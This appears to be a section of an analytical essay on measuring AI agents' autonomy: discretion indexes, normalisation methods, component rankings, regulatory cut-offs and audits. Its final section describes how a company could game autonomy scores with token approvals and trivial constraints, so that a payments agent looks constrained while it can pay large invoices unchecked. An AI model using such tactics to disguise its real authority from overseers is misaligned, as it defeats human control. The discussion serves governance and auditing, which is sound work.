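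Reweighting an index can change which of two agents scores higher. In one respect this is worse than the problem with levels, where relabelling can reverse a comparison of averages but never changes which of two agents has the higher level.

One defense of an index is that its weights can't be wrong because the formula defines what it measures. Hand (1996), in *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*, traces much of the dispute over Stevens's rule to a disagreement about what measurement is. In representational measurement, numbers represent relations that already hold among things, as lengths do for rods laid side by side, while in operational measurement the procedure defines the quantity. Hand gives price indices and quality-of-life scales as examples of quantities defined by their ingredients, and argues that they are useful if people share the same conventions and the results predict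 other things.

On that view, the formula alone makes it true that "the purchasing agent has more discretion". That's a reasonable position for a researcher who wants to know whether the index rises or falls with divided government, but it won't satisfy a manager who wants to know which agent to worry about.

### When one component offsets another

When a formula combines components into one score, a high value on one can offset a low value on another, which statisticians call compensation. An agent that decides 60 percent of actions, subject to half the types of constraint, gets the same discretion score (0.30) as one that decides 30 percent of actions with no constraints.

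Multiplying the components limits how far a high score on one can offset a low score on another, so an agent with no powers scores 0. Adding them sets no such limit, which explains the high total for the two chatbots that could only talk.

Letting a constraint offset a power is reasonable when the constraint limits that power, as a cap on refunds limits the power to issue them. The discretion index, however, lets every constraint offset every power, including powers it does not limit.

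Before adding components, an analyst also has to put them on a common scale. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes nine ways to do this. Two of the simplest are to rank the cases and to apply the min-max formula:

score = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Here are both methods applied to three agents' spending limits, with the ranks spaced evenly from 0 to 1.

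| Agent | Spending limit | By rank | By min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office supplies | $500 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel | $5,000 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Treasury | $1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |

The min-max method puts the travel agent almost level with the office supplies agent, because the treasury agent's limit is so much higher than theirs. Ranking puts the travel agent halfway between the other two. Suppose we add another component, such as the share of actions left to the agent, on which the office supplies agent scores 0.2 and the travel agent scores 0. The office supplies agent then has a higher total than the travel agent under min-max, but a lower one under ranking.

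The OECD, which publishes composite indexes itself, says that users often misinterpret them, partly because the method behind the number is hard to see.

### Ranking by components

Another option is to keep the components separate and rank one agent above another only if it is at least as high on every component and higher on at least one. Velleman and Wilkinson describe such a scale for patients with up to four symptoms. A patient with all four is worse off than one with only two. But two patients who each have a different pair of symptoms may have different illnesses, so neither ranks above the other.

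The results depend on which components we choose. In the fictional company's setup A, the payments agent decides 12 kinds of action under five constraints, and in setup B it decides six kinds under no constraints. If the components are the number of powers and the number of constraints, we can't rank the two setups, because A has more powers and B has fewer constraints.

If each action is a component, we can rank the setups. The agent in setup A decides everything that the agent in setup B decides, and just as freely. All five of A's constraints fall on actions that B's agent has no say in, such as choosing suppliers. A therefore ranks above B, as most people would expect, though neither the autonomy level nor the discretion index showed this. Setup C ranks above A because it adds six powers and no constraints. Splitting the fixed instructions in two doesn't change these rankings.

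But the method leaves many pairs unranked. In the version of setup B with payment powers in place of the clerical ones, the agent is freer than A's with large payments, but it can't dispute invoices or name files, and A's agent can. We may well think that B's agent now has more authority, but to say so we have to give unchecked payments more weight than disputes and file names.

The share of agent pairs that can't be ranked grows quickly with the number of powers compared. Four yes-or-no powers give 16 possible agents and 120 pairs. In 55 of those pairs, each agent has a power the other lacks, so neither ranks higher. With ten powers, 89 percent of pairs have no ranking. The share is probably lower among real agents, because an agent with one payment power often has others.

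A compromise is to accept a ranking if it holds under every set of weights that anyone would seriously defend. The order C, A, B passes this test because it held for every unequal set of weights tried earlier. The order of the refunds and purchasing agents fails because it changes when the weight on constraints falls by a tenth.

### Cut-offs in laws and company rules

Laws often have to settle yes-or-no questions, such as whether an agent needs a license, and determine who pays when it causes damage. Levels suit this well because a rule can attach a duty to a level, and the people who must follow the rule can understand it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel warn that without gradations, regulators would apply the same standards to very different agents, which would burden harmless ones or leave gaps in the regulation of dangerous ones.

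The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but it doesn't specify those levels or tie particular duties to them. Its strictest duties depend mainly on what people use a system for.

Proposals from industry are more specific. Reavis, who heads the Cloud Security Alliance, outlines six autonomy levels and suggests who might have to authorize each.

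| Level | What the agent may do | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Act once a human approves each action | Business owner |
| 2 | Carry out a plan that a human has approved | Manager and security team |
| 3 | Decide within set limits and refer other cases to a human | Formal review board |
| 4 | Act across a broad area while humans watch for problems | Senior executives |

At level 0 the system only gives information. Reavis considers level 5, where an agent may set its own goals, unsuitable for any company today. Reavis offers the scheme for discussion and wonders whether three levels would be enough.

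Zheng and colleagues, whose permission levels are in use at ExxonMobil, also want few levels, because the lawyers and risk managers who take part in the reviews may ignore a scheme they find too complicated. They nickname each level after the human's role, from "hands on" at A1 through "eyes on" at A3 to "mind off" at A5. They expect most applications to stay at A3 or below and want much stronger justification for anything higher, which makes the line between A3 and A4 an informal cut-off.

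Soder and colleagues argue that autonomy levels would help a court decide whether each party took reasonable care, given how much control it had. They also suggest insuring agents so that victims are paid promptly, as with automated vehicles in Britain.

A discretion index would make a poor cut-off. If a regulator required a license for any agent scoring above 0.40, a lawyer could move the payments agent across that line by merging or splitting its fixed instructions. It would also be hard to explain to a judge why 0.41 is dangerous and 0.39 isn't, whereas courts know how to decide whether a manager had to approve a payment.

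But a cut-off discards a lot of information. In an example from the OECD's handbook, one country is 25 percent above the average on some indicator and another is 300 percent above, yet both would get the same label under a threshold of 20 percent. Autonomy levels lose information in the same way, since agents with very different spending limits can be at the same level. Reavis addresses this by setting controls for each combination of level and type of action, so that a level 3 agent handling money would need limits on amounts and vendors. A law could also write the dollar limit directly into the rule, in which case less would depend on the level.

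### Changes over time and differences between sectors

An index is better than autonomy levels for measuring whether companies are giving agents more authority than they did last year, or whether banks give them more than hospitals do. Suppose a bank's agents each decide 60 percent of the actions in their mandates, under three of ten types of constraint. The bank then adds spending caps and expiry dates to every mandate. The average discretion score falls from 0.42 to 0.30, but the agents' autonomy levels don't change. An agent that needs approval only for large payments, for example, stays at level 4.

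A five-level scale could easily miss the small differences that matter in this kind of research. In Epstein and O'Halloran's data, for example, divided government lowers discretion by 0.04.

Arbitrary weights distort this comparison less because the same weights apply in both years. That protection disappears if companies start writing longer mandates with more fixed instructions. An analyst should therefore use the same list of constraints and the same rules for dividing up mandates for both years, and check whether the trend holds under other weights. Measures of discretion in EU law can rank the same laws in opposite orders, so a trend that appears in only one measure deserves little trust.

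Even a reliable trend needs careful interpretation near the ends of the scale. Velleman and Wilkinson note that fractions bounded by 0 and 1, such as the delegation ratio, fit none of Stevens's four types of measurement scale. A rise from 0.50 to 0.55 cuts the share of actions that a company keeps for itself by a tenth, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts it in half. Which change counts as larger depends on whether we care more about the share the agent gained or the share the company has left.

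### Gaming the scores

Hand warns that when a stand-in for what we care about is used as a means of control, it can distort people's objectives, and gives school league tables as an example. The same could happen with autonomy scores once something depends on them. If level 4 agents need an executive's signature and level 2 agents don't, the developers of a level 4 agent have a reason to describe it as level 2.

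A single token approval can lower a level, and a handful of trivial constraints can lower an index. Suppose the company removes all five real constraints from setup A. The agent rises to level 5 and its discretion score doubles to 0.60. The company then adds five new ones:

- The manager must approve the wording of payment reminders.
- No refund may exceed $1 million.
- The agent must report once a year how many files it has named.
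- The power to sort expenses expires in 2099.
- Every file name must begin with the date.

These belong to the same five types as the constraints the company removed, so the score goes back to 0.30. Requiring approval for reminders brings the agent back to level 4, unless the rater counts only important approvals. The constraint frequency ratio is also the same as before, at 5/20. The agent can now pay a $90,000 invoice without asking anyone, but reporting both the level and the index wouldn't reveal this.

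Ranking by components is harder to manipulate, but one trivial constraint can still make two agents impossible to compare. The new version has more freedom over invoices, refunds and suppliers, so nobody could rank it below the original. But it needs approval for the wording of its reminders, which the original did not, so nobody could rank it above the original either.

Reavis asks how anyone would verify that an agent operates at its claimed level, and what an audit would look like. Reavis answers in part that software should enforce the limits, since a policy that restricts an agent to test systems means little if the agent can reach live ones. The independent tests behind an autonomy certificate could also help, if they check the limits that matter. For example, an auditor could ask a test copy of the payments agent for a $300 refund to find out whether its cap is $200 or $1 million.
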